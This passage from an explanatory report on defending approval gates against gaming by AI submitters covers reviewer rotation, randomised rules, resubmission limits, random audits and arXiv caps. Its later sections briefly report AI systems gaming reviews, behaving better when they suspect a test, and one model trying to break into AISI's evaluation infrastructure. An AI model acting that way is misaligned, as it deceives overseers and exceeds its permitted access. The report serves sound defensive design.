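A 50% cap suits the case of a deal between one author and one reviewer over one paper. It is too loose against an operator who would accept any lenient reviewer, because the chances add up. If the operator can make a submission match two of the registry's four lenient reviewers, each could have a 50% chance of getting it, so one of them certainly would. With a 10% cap, the four have at most a 40% chance between them, compared with 20% in a plain lottery. A gatekeeper that handles many filings from the same sources should therefore set the cap well below 50% and accept somewhat worse matches.

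### Evidence on rotation

Rotation is an established defence against corruption. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* describes how customs administrations move officials between offices at regular intervals. The effect is hard to measure because nobody has reliable figures on bribery before and after rotation.

Abbink tested staff rotation in a laboratory in Bonn, in a study described in *Staff Rotation* (1999) and published in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*. In each of 30 rounds, a participant playing a firm could offer a bribe to one playing a public official. If the official accepted, both had a 0.3% chance of losing all their earnings. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave both players 36 points, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 points and the official 30 but took 3 points from each of the 16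 other participants.

When the same firm and official played together throughout, firms offered an average bribe of 2.93 points and officials made the corrupt decision 43.3% of the time. When the pairs changed at random every round, the average bribe fell to 1.65 points and corrupt decisions fell to 14.3%. Officials who took a bribe were also less likely to do anything in return.

In later experiments, rotation mostly made officials less corrupt, but it didn't always deter firms from offering bribes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found that rotation didn't reduce the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer bad decisions as a result. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries were less likely to reciprocate bribes from strangers.

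These experiments are good evidence that rotation disrupts collusion. They are weaker evidence that it disrupts prediction, because a bribe depends on trust between two people, while a submitter can learn to predict a reviewer without the reviewer's cooperation or knowledge.

*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018), a field study from Florida, is closer to ordinary review. Jin and Lee compared restaurant inspections before and after a change of inspector. After allowing for differences in strictness, they found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous one had on their second visit. They think this is probably because inspectors pay more attention the first time they see a restaurant. A new reviewer at an approval gate may therefore catch faults that a familiar one has stopped noticing, whether or not the submitter is gaming the review. Rotation may do less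 about the rising approval rates among reviewers of AI-written code, because those rates rose with each reviewer's total experience, which reviewers keep when they change posts.

Company audits are a less encouraging comparison. US rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over after five years. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used the US audit regulator's data and found little sign that a new partner improved the audit, while the hours spent on it rose after the change. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found a benefit in China, where auditors required more corrections to company accounts in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. The extra corrections in the last year suggest that partners work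 more carefully when they know a colleague will soon look at the same accounts.

Abbink lists the costs of rotation, though the experiment didn't measure them. Staff have to settle into a new job each time, and they need broader training, which tends to mean higher salaries. For a registry with 20 specialists, it makes sense to rotate them within groups of related fields and announce that a successor will see their files, which may provide some of the benefit found in China.

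### Drawing the rule at random

A gatekeeper can also randomise the rule instead of the reviewer, as in the earlier coin toss between the laboratory tests and the user manual. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk analyse a gatekeeper that publishes several rules and draws one for each applicant. Applicants know the rules and the odds, but not which rule they will get.

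They identify three ways this discourages gaming, which they call dilution, deterrence and settling. Suppose the registry has one rule for the tests and one for the manual, and an applicant with a poor product considers faking what it lacks. Approval is worth 2, so satisfying only one rule is worth 1 on average. The cost of faking both is the sum of the costs of faking each.

| Mechanism | Cost of faking | If the registry always uses the same known rule | If it draws one of the two rules |
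|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | 0.6 for the tests, 1.5 for the manual | Fakes whatever the rule covers and always passes | Fakes only the tests and passes half the time |
| Deterrence | 1.2 for each | Fakes whatever the rule covers and always passes | Fakes nothing and fails |
| Settling | Nothing for the tests, which are already good enough, and 1.2 for the manual | Always passes, faking the manual if necessary | Fakes nothing and passes half the time |

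By the same arithmetic, mixing is useless when the cost of faking is very low or very high. If each part costs 0.5 to fake, the applicant fakes both and always passes. If each costs more than 2, nobody fakes anything under either system. Geary and Gouk found the same pattern when they tested decision trees. A random choice between two trees was more accurate than the best single tree only at intermediate costs of gaming, by up to 15 percentage points on house-price data, 8 on consumer credit and 13 on card fraud. This is a worry for any approval process with AI submitters, because AI makes many signs easier to fake and so pushes costs towards the range where mixing does nothing.

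Using more than two trees added little and sometimes made the results worse. Each of the two rules should be accurate, but a trick that satisfies one shouldn't also satisfy the other. For example, two checklists that both reward good prose are effectively one rule. Mixing the rules can also hurt deserving applicants who fail one of them.

A secret rule becomes less accurate as applicants learn it, but a published mixture doesn't, because applicants have nothing left to find out. In the card-fraud test, a hidden tree did as well as the mixture or better at first, but its accuracy had fallen below the mixture's once applicants had pooled about 100 reported outcomes. An operator with ten filings a week would have 100 outcomes in ten weeks, though a real submitter would probably learn more slowly, because the simulated applicants had a list of candidate rules to choose from.

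#### Making the chance of approval rise gradually

Braverman and Garg had earlier studied rules under which a better application raises the chance of approval instead of guaranteeing it, in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020). The lender from the earlier examples could refuse everyone with less than $8,000, approve everyone with more than $12,000, and raise the chance of a loan by 25 percentage points per $1,000 in between. Padding a statement by $1,000 then brings an expected gain of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which equals its cost, so nobody has a reason to do it.

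With 1,000 applicants spread evenly between zero and $20,000, this gradual rule makes about 50 wrong decisions. The published $14,000 cut-off makes none, but only because 200 deserving people pad their statements, each spending effort worth half a loan on average. Braverman and Garg measure a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the effort it forces on qualified applicants. The gradual rule is more efficient here, because 50 mistakes are a smaller loss than effort worth 100 loans. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of assumptions about how much effort gaming takes, the most efficient rule gives no one a reason to misrepresent their features.

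The gatekeeper will be tempted to abandon such a rule. Once nobody pads, the statements are accurate, and the lender could avoid all 50 mistakes by quietly approving exactly the applicants who have more than $10,000. But applicants would start padding again once they noticed. Braverman and Garg prove that every randomised rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one creates this temptation. Geary and Gouk add that randomisation is credible only if the gatekeeper makes the random draws as announced, which may require audits or publicly verifiable random numbers.

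Some laws may also require identical applicants to get identical outcomes, which random assignment can't guarantee. Braverman and Garg suggest giving the gatekeeper less precise information instead. In some of their examples, a fixed rule is more accurate with a noisy signal than with an exact one, because applicants gain less from gaming it. The noise can also make the rule fairer to groups that find gaming harder. An institution may find this approach easier to stick to, since it can't act on details it never received.

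Some research funders use chance in their decisions. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites the Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy, which extended a trial of partial randomisation for its small research grants in 2025. In these partial lotteries, reviewers decide the clear cases, and a random draw selects among the applications they can't reliably separate.

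### How much already depends on the draw

Under random assignment, two equally good submissions can get different verdicts because different people reviewed them. The two NeurIPS experiments, which each had separate committees review the same set of about 10% of submissions, show how common this is. In 2021, the committees weren't told that the papers were duplicates.

Both committees reject most papers at a selective conference, which keeps the overall disagreement rates of 25.9% and 23.0% moderate. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted in 2021. With random decisions, it would have been about 77%. The committees agreed even less about the best papers, choosing 29 and 25 for special presentation with only three in common. However, many of the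 disagreements were about borderline papers. If disagreements over papers that a committee had marked as close calls are counted as agreement, the rate of inconsistent decisions falls from 23% to 16%.

Acceptance at some conferences may increasingly depend on which reviewers a paper gets. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, fitted a simulation to the first-round ratings at ICLR. With 2023's numbers of papers and reviews, a new set of reviewers would have accepted 56% of the papers that the first set accepted. For 2027 the figure is 47%, and chance alone would give 32%. A paper in the top tenth by quality now has a one-in-four chance of rejection, up from about one in eight. Most of the latest fall in agreement came from using fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale. Returning to the 2026 number of reviews would take about 50 working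 years of reviewers' time, but would raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% only from 58.5% to 60.8%.

This inconsistency exists wherever several people review, so random assignment isn't its main cause. A registry that sent every chemistry submission to the same chemist would judge them consistently, but it would also apply that chemist's quirks to all of them. Cortes and Lawrence similarly argue that two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong, and that some variation can keep one type of paper from being rejected every time. Experienced submitters can avoid unfavorable reviewers when assignments are predictable, so random assignment spreads that risk more evenly.

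### Free resubmission rewards persistence

The main weakness of random assignment is that a rejected submitter can simply try again. Suppose the registry's four lenient reviewers would approve a weak submission and the other 16 would reject it. One filing has a 20% chance of reaching a lenient reviewer. If the registry allows free resubmission and draws a new reviewer each time, the chance of reaching at least one in five attempts is

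1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

A rule against using the same reviewer twice, though it seems fair, raises the figure to 72%, because every rejection removes a strict reviewer from the draw. Without the rule, if 1,000 weak submissions each get up to five attempts, the registry carries out about 3,360 reviews instead of 1,000 and approves 672 submissions instead of 200.

Honest applicants benefit from extra attempts too, but they need far fewer. Suppose any reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good submission:

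| Independent reviews allowed | Weak submission passes | Good submission passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 2 | 36% | 99% |
| 3 | 49% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 67% | 99.999% |

A second review helps honest applicants, but almost all the gain from further reviews goes to weak submissions. Real approval processes are less clear-cut. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, 14.9% of papers that one committee rejected would have passed the other, and many of them may have deserved to. The chance of passing also falls with each further rejection, since papers that keep failing are more likely to be bad.

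Panels help somewhat. If three reviewers decide by majority, a weak submission passes only if at least two of them are lenient, which happens in about 9% of draws. Five attempts still give it a 37% chance of passing at least once, and each submission needs three reviews instead of one.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, examine which papers are worth resubmitting. In their model, an author can keep trying a prestigious conference or publish at once in a less attractive place. If the conference is worth *V* times as much as the alternative, and each round of waiting multiplies the value of publication by *η*, it pays to keep trying whenever the chance of acceptance per round is above

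(1 − η) / (V − η).

Suppose a conference is worth three times as much to an author as a guaranteed alternative. An author who loses 30% of the value with each round of review should keep resubmitting if the chance of acceptance in each round is above 13%. For an author who loses only 5%, the threshold is 2.4%. An AI submitter that files with little effort and loses little by waiting is like the second author. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a conference usually needs a stricter pass mark than the quality it is aiming for, because patient authors eventually get weaker papers through. The stricter mark also rejects more good papers in each round.

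#### Keep the first reviewer or the first decision

The registry can remove the benefit of repeated draws by returning each resubmission to the reviewer who first saw it. A weak submission's chance of getting a lenient reviewer then stays at 20%, however often it comes back. Unlike a new reviewer, the original reviewer has also seen the earlier version and can check whether the applicant has fixed the fault or only changed the wording.

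But this means an applicant who draws a bad reviewer is stuck with them. If one of the 20 reviewers rejects everything, the 500 applicants a year assigned to that reviewer have no way to get approved. Because the reviewer stays the same for each submission, the submitter can also learn the reviewer's habits from one round to the next.

Instead, the registry could draw a new reviewer and pass on the first decision with its reasons. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, which used only a simple model, keeping past reviews reduced reviewers' workload, sometimes marginally, without lowering the quality of accepted papers. But the first verdict can influence the next. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) found that novice reviewers were biased against papers they knew had been rejected before, even when they put real effort into the review. A new reviewer should therefore record a verdict before reading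 the earlier decision, then explain any disagreement.

It also helps to treat a revised submission differently from a complaint about the decision. If the applicant says it has fixed the faults, the first reviewer can quickly check the fixes. If it says the rejection was wrong, the registry can send the unchanged submission to two new reviewers and overturn the decision only if both would approve it. Allowing one such appeal raises a weak submission's chance of passing from 20% to about 23%, and a good submission's chance from 90% to 98%. Each appeal requires two extra reviews, and the registry has to recognise a resubmission even if the operator rewords it and files it through a linked account.

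## Run randomised deep audits

Secret criteria and randomly assigned reviewers make a decision harder to predict, but the reviewer still judges only a document. A deep audit checks whether the document is true. An auditor might visit the laboratory that ran the tests, ask a bank where a deposit came from or rerun the code behind a chart. A submitter that can predict every reviewer could write a fake test report that all 20 reviewers at the example registry would accept, but the report will fail if an auditor phones the laboratory.

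The submitter also can't predict which filings an auditor will check. If the registry draws 2% of submissions at random, an operator with a complete record of past draws still knows only that the next filing has a 2% chance of being audited. The registry can publish this rate without revealing which filings it will draw, whereas a secret pass mark loses its value as submitters learn it.

Audits only help with claims that can be checked against facts. An auditor can find out whether 60 patients took part in a trial, but not whether a paper's contribution is important. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, rewriting a paper's presentation without changing its evidence raised automated reviewers' scores. A paper rewritten this way might easily pass a deep audit.

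### Why the draw should be random

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. An inspector decides whether to check and the other side decides whether to cheat, each without knowing what the other will do.

Suppose the registry's 10-hour deep audits catch 80% of gamed filings, and each gamed filing that slips through does as much harm as losing 250 staff hours. If the registry audited everything and punished gaming severely, nobody would game and the audits would waste staff time, but if it then stopped auditing, gaming would become worthwhile again. Auditing in a fixed pattern, such as every fiftieth filing or only new applicants, doesn't solve this, because an operator who remembers past audits can file honestly in those cases and game the rest.

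The only stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably. The registry audits just often enough that submitters gain nothing on average by gaming, and submitters game just often enough that audits save as many hours as they take. An audit takes 10 hours and, if the filing is gamed, prevents 0.8 × 250 = 200 hours of harm on average, so random audits break even when 5% of filings are gamed. That 5% doesn't depend on the penalty. If the registry doubles the penalty, it can deter gaming with fewer audits, so it cuts back until gaming returns to 5%.

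The registry can escape this by announcing an audit rate slightly above the break-even point and keeping to it even when the audits find almost nothing. Applicants then no longer gain from gaming the review. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) treats audits this way: in its model, applicants know the chance of detection before they decide what to do. The commitment is hardest to keep when 2,000 staff hours of audits have found no fraud in a year and someone suggests using those hours for something else. The registry should therefore write the audit rate into its rules instead of deciding it each year.

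### When gaming stops paying

The chance of catching a gamed filing, *q*, is the audit rate multiplied by the chance that a deep audit detects the gaming. Let *g* be the submitter's gain from a gamed filing that escapes, and *S* the sanction for one that doesn't. A gamed filing then earns (1 − q)g − qS on average, so gaming doesn't pay when

qS > (1 − q)g.

At the registry, a 2% audit rate and 80% detection give *q* = 0.016, so the sanction has to exceed 61.5 times the gain. More audits reduce that figure quickly, but they are expensive:

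| Audit rate | Chance of catching one gamed filing | Sanction needed | Staff hours a year | Chance of catching at least one of 50 gamed filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 61.5g | 2,000 | 55% |
| 5% | 4% | 24g | 5,000 | 87% |
| 10% | 8% | 11.5g | 10,000 | 98% |
| 20% | 16% | 5.25g | 20,000 | over 99.9% |

The quality of the audits matters as much as their number. If auditors detect only 40% of gamed filings, the sanction needed at a 2% audit rate rises to 124g.

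Sanctions this large are often impossible to collect. If a gamed approval is worth $10,000, the registry would have to take $615,000 from the applicant, and a small company would go bankrupt before paying that much. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti cap penalties in their model. Without a cap, a gatekeeper could save money by auditing almost nobody and threatening enormous penalties, since submitters respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by what they stand to lose.

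The choice of audit rate and penalty affects honest applicants too, because audits make mistakes. Suppose a deep audit wrongly condemns 1% of the honest filings it checks. At a 2% audit rate, about two innocent applicants a year pay 61.5g each. At 10%, about ten pay 11.5g each. The totals are similar, but a penalty that destroys a company probably does more harm than five that companies can survive. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a gatekeeper that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare audits with severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers more frequent audits with lighter penalties. In their model, the best amount of auditing is just enough to deter gaming, and any more mainly adds false accusations.

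The calculation above assumes that the applicant couldn't get approved honestly. If it could, an applicant that is caught also loses an approval it might have earned, so a smaller sanction is enough. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's main example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or falsify a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2. Being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. With a 40% chance, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The applicant will make the same choice at any detection rate above 20%, as long as it can afford to earn the credential.

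### What changes for large operators

At a 2% audit rate, a single gamed filing has a 98.4% chance of going undetected, while an operator with 50 gamed filings has only a 45% chance of never being caught. But if each detection affects only the filing concerned, getting caught does little to deter the operator. An operator with 500 filings a year could game them all, lose about 8 and keep the gains from the other 492.

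Suppose that one detection leads the registry to check everything else the operator filed that year and cancel every gamed approval. If the follow-up finds them all, the operator profits only if every gamed filing goes undetected, so *n* gamed filings earn an average of n × 0.984ⁿ × g. That average peaks at about 23g, with about 62 gamed filings. Even without a fine, the operator's best choice falls from 500 gamed filings to about 62, and its expected profit falls by about 95%.

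Stopping the operator completely still requires a sanction of 61.5g, because it could choose to game only one filing. But large operators have more to lose from a suspension. A one-year suspension costs this operator the profit on 500 filings, which is more than 61.5g if an honest filing earns at least an eighth of what gaming one would. A company with a single product has much less to lose. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when the same audit rate applies to everyone, the best rate usually deters those who would lose most from being caught and allows some gaming by the rest. That is a reasonable result for a registry mainly worried about submitters that file hundreds of times.

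Suspension works only if the registry knows which filings belong together. If the operator spreads its 500 filings over 300 linked accounts and the registry suspends only the account it caught, the operator loses fewer than two filings on average. A deep audit should therefore also establish who prepared the submission and which other submissions came from the same system.

### Evidence from government audits

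Nobody seems to have run a field experiment with random audits of AI submitters, but governments have tested audits on village officials, mayors, factories and taxpayers. The results show what can make audits fail.

#### Roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with government money, typically about $8,800. Each project usually had about a 4% chance of being audited by the government's audit agency. At a planning meeting before construction started, the study's staff told 283 of the villages that the agency would definitely audit their project, and the agency confirmed this by letter about two months later.

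To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and calculated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken had four short test roads built to find out how much material normally goes missing without theft. On average, 24% of the reported spending across all the villages was unaccounted for. The threat of an audit reduced this figure by about eight percentage points, which Olken found more than justified the cost of the audits.

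Even so, almost 20% of the money was missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. Most of the auditors' findings concerned procedure and couldn't have proved a crime, and prosecutions were rare. The main threat was that auditors would read out their results at a village meeting. The audit rate was 100%, but *q* and *S* were both much smaller than that suggests. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives in audited villages, which Olken takes as a sign that some corruption changed form.

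An approval gate can make the same mistake if its auditors check signatures and dates instead of visiting the laboratory. Submitters may also switch to faking whatever the auditors don't check. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that when submitters have several overlapping ways to cheat and the number of checks is limited, choosing the best combination of checks is NP-hard. In practice, checking for one way of cheating achieves little if the submitter can easily use another.

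#### Municipalities in Brazil

Brazil has chosen municipalities to audit by public lottery since 2003. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends one or two weeks examining accounts and inspecting public works, and the government publishes the report and sends it to prosecutors. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely.

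The lottery let Avis and colleagues fairly compare, within each round, municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. Both groups had the same chance of selection, so the 8% measures how much more careful mayors become after experiencing an audit, not how much the whole programme deters corruption. Paperwork errors and other mismanagement didn't fall.

News of other people's audits had a similar effect. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with a local AM radio station, but had no such effect in places without local media. Mayors couldn't easily work out their risk of being audited, because the chance was only 1.3% in an average lottery and the number of lotteries varied from one to seven a year. The risk over a full term of office ranged from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state. This is a reason for a gatekeeper to publicise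 its audits and express the risk over a year of filing, since applicants may dismiss a 2% risk per filing.

Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig that changed audit risk directly. In May 2009, the government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The announcement raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points and reduced the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%.

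The same programme did less to change the behaviour of civil servants. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that management improved only in highly corrupt municipalities, and only for four years. They call this surprising, because Brazilian law allows severe sanctions for corrupt officials. A legal sanction adds little to *S* if officials don't expect to face it.

#### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

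In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay their own auditors. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually did, according to a research summary by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

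Duflo and colleagues tested a different system on 473 plants. For half of them, the experimenters assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Auditors knew there was a 20% chance that someone would repeat their measurements without warning, and in the second year their pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

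The experiment made all its changes at once, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the repeat checks and how much from the new way of paying. But some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The registry should therefore choose and pay the auditors itself, even if it charges applicants for the cost. It should also check some of the audits by repeating them. If it repeats 20%, the time budgeted for 200 audits would cover about 167 audits and 33 repeats.

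#### Taxpayers in Denmark

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected people in both groups. Both the audits and the letters led people to report more of the income that only they could report, but had no effect on income that employers or banks had already reported for them.

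The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* reports that people evaded tax on 37% of self-reported income, but on only 0.3% of income that a third party also reported. Audits therefore had little evasion left to deter in third-party-reported income, which made up 95% of all income.

This suggests reducing the need for deep audits before adding more of them. If laboratories send their results straight to the registry, an applicant can't alter them on the way, and auditors can spend their 2,000 hours on claims that nobody else can confirm. A laboratory can still lie, especially if the applicant pays it, as the factories in Gujarat paid their auditors.

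### Which submissions to draw from

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, work out whom to audit when an institution can verify some facts about applicants but has to rely on the applicants for others. When approval depends on reaching a pass mark, the best policy is to not audit reports that can't be false, audit any that can't be true, and give everyone else who could have gained by lying the same chance of an audit.

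The chance of an audit has to be equal because every lie that leads to approval is worth the same to the submitter. If the registry audited claims about safety tests less often than claims about user numbers, submitters would lie about safety tests. Identifying who could have gained from lying is NP-hard in general but easy in many ordinary cases. For example, an applicant whose independently confirmed results are already above the pass mark had no reason to lie about the rest.

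Grants are harder, because the number of winners is fixed and whether an applicant gains by lying depends on everyone else's score. Auditing the winners at random is still close to the best policy. If a funder makes *k* awards, audits *B* of them and always detects a lie, then applicants can't expect to gain by lying when (1 + c)(B/k) ≥ 1, where *c* is the penalty as a multiple of an award's value. This is the registry's condition with perfect detection and *g* set to 1. A funder that audits 10 of its 100 grants needs a penalty worth at least nine grants.

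The registry should therefore draw its audit sample after approval. Rejected submitters have gained nothing, so auditing their submissions wastes effort. If the registry approves half of its 10,000 submissions, 200 audits cover 4% of approvals instead of 2% of all submissions. The sanction needed then falls from 61.5g to about 30g without any more audits. Reviewers also won't know, when they make their decisions, which ones someone will check. If an approval would be hard to reverse, the registry can make the draw between the decision and the date the approval takes effect.

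### Proving that the draw was fair

An applicant chosen for an expensive audit may suspect that the registry picked it on purpose, and outsiders may suspect that the registry spares its friends. Brazil deals with this by holding its draw in public, alongside the national lottery. A registry can get a similar guarantee with a few steps each quarter:

1. The registry numbers its approved submissions and tells each applicant its number.
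2. It chooses a secret number and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that won't match if the registry later changes the number. It also names a future draw of a public lottery.
3. After the lottery, a published program combines the winning numbers with the secret number and selects 50 submissions.
4. Once the auditors have collected their evidence, the registry reveals the secret number so that anyone can rerun the program.

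The lottery prevents the registry from choosing a secret number that spares someone from an audit. Because the number is secret, submitters can't run the program themselves and prepare before the auditors arrive.

The registry shouldn't exempt applicants it has just audited. In Brazil, a municipality couldn't be drawn again until several lotteries had passed, at one point 12. An operator with persistent memory would notice such a gap and exploit it. Brazil defended better against prediction within each audit, by giving auditors a random selection of projects to inspect, such as a school building or a purchase of medicine, and not letting them choose others. If the registry likewise picks at random which claims to verify, a submitter that has been through ten audits still won't know which claims the next auditor will check.

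### Combining chance with suspicion

Most gatekeepers will also want to audit filings that look suspicious, such as those from the 40 companies that shared a camera. Targeted audits usually find more gaming per hour of auditing, but submitters can learn to avoid the warning signs, and a filing that raises no suspicion faces only the random audits. If the registry moves half of its 200 audits to flagged filings, the random audit rate among approvals falls from 4% to 2%, and the sanction needed to deter well-disguised gaming rises back to 61.5g.

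The right split between random and targeted audits depends on how good the flags are, which the registry can estimate each year by comparing the results of the two. If targeted audits find gaming no more often than random ones, submitters have probably learned to avoid the flags, or the flags never worked. The letter announcing an audit shouldn't reveal which kind it is.

### Estimating how much gaming gets through

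A gatekeeper can also use random audits to estimate how common gaming is, which ordinary review can't do because it has already approved the gamed submissions. If 6 of 200 randomly audited submissions turn out to be gamed, the best estimate is 3%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1.1% to 6.4%.

The registry also has to allow for the cases its auditors miss. If they detect 80% of gamed approvals, a detected rate of 3% means an estimated true rate of 3.75%, with a range of roughly 1.4% to 8%, or about 70 to 400 of the 5,000 approvals a year. Similarly, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) presents its counts of cheating by AI models as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

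The 80% is an estimate. The registry could test its auditors by mixing 20 convincing fake submissions, prepared by staff, into the real audits. If the auditors catch 16, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%. The test is worth repeating, because detection will get worse if submitters learn faster than auditors do.

These estimates should include only the random audits, because targeted ones would make gaming look more common than it is. Using half of the audits for flagged filings therefore makes the estimates less precise. Three cases in 100 random audits still give 3%, but the interval widens to between 0.6% and 8.5%, without allowing for missed cases.

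A gatekeeper should be careful with year-on-year changes too. A fall from six cases to three in 200 audits could easily be chance, and even finding none would be consistent with a true rate of 1.5%. Combining several years gives a better estimate, provided the registry hasn't changed what its auditors check.

### Audits when the submitter is an AI system

A gatekeeper could also test an AI submitter directly, for example by sending it an invented call for applications with an easy opportunity to cheat. But recent models often suspect that they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). A system that suspects a test may behave better than usual, so a good result is only weak evidence that it doesn't cheat in its real filings.

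Selecting filings for audit at random after approval avoids this problem. The system can't detect a coming audit while it prepares a filing, because the registry hasn't yet decided whether to audit that filing. If the system suspects an audit anyway, that may even help, because the registry wants submitters to treat every filing as if it might be audited.

Real filings also reflect what the system has learned. The models in Shao, Ren and colleagues' test cases misbehaved only when they had a memory of what had earned good ratings. A staged test of a fresh copy, which lacks the memory the deployed system has built up over hundreds of filings, could miss the problem. If a gatekeeper runs staged tests, the operator should have to hand over the system with its memory intact.

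The deterrence condition assumes that someone weighs the sanction against the gain. An operator can do that, but a system that has drifted into gaming without being told to may not. In that case the audit is useful mainly because the operator learns what happened. The registry should describe the false claim precisely enough for the operator to find the fault in its system, even though this reveals something about how the auditors work. An operator who expects to be sanctioned for its system's gaming also has a reason to audit a sample of filings before submitting them.

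Once an audit begins, an AI system can also quickly fabricate laboratory notes, emails or earlier drafts to support a false claim. Auditors should therefore prefer evidence that the submitter doesn't control, such as records from the bank or a physical sample of the product, and ask for any other evidence at short notice.

They should also keep their own tools and the list of selected filings away from any system the submitter can reach. AISI describes a model given a test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

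Auditing may get harder as AI systems improve. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how model audits, behaviour monitoring and incident investigations could get worse. It covers oversight of the AI systems themselves, whereas a registry that verifies a laboratory test depends less on understanding the system that wrote the application. But if better forgeries cut the registry's detection rate from 80% to 40%, it would have to double its audit rate to keep the same chance of catching a gamed filing.

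## Limit resubmissions and detect probing

A deep audit can catch a false claim, but a probe needn't contain one. For example, an operator might file a truthful application without the user manual to see whether the reviewer objects. The evidence of probing is in the series of filings, so a gatekeeper can keep its own records and look for series that only make sense as experiments. It can also limit how many filings each submitter makes.

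### Recent limits at arXiv and NIH

arXiv is the largest server for preprints, which are papers that researchers make public, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each one meets basic scholarly standards. Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit at most two papers per calendar month and have at most three active submissions at a time, in every field. A rejected paper still uses up one of the month's two slots, because moderators have spent time on it. The limit on active submissions dates from 2024, as 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

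Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, attributes the rule to the growth in submissions. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets that month. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write independent papers, and moderators restricted the few people who far exceeded it. Boboris calls the new cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

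The stated aim is to divide moderators' time fairly, not to stop gaming. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of that time. As a result, good papers can wait days or weeks.

Avasthi (2026), an advocate of preprints, replies that if a few authors cause the problem, arXiv should target them. The cap counts only the person who clicks "submit", and arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who does it. A paper mill, a business that mass-produces papers for sale, can also rotate its submitters, and the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit this way. Avasthi expects the cap to be noticed by a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work or a student posting thesis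 chapters.

Avasthi would rather have arXiv check provenance, meaning the raw data, code and version histories that real research produces. Papers with these records would go through quickly, and the rest would wait for a closer look. This would help against papers with no real research behind them, but it would do less against probing, because a submitter with real data can still vary its submissions to see what passes.

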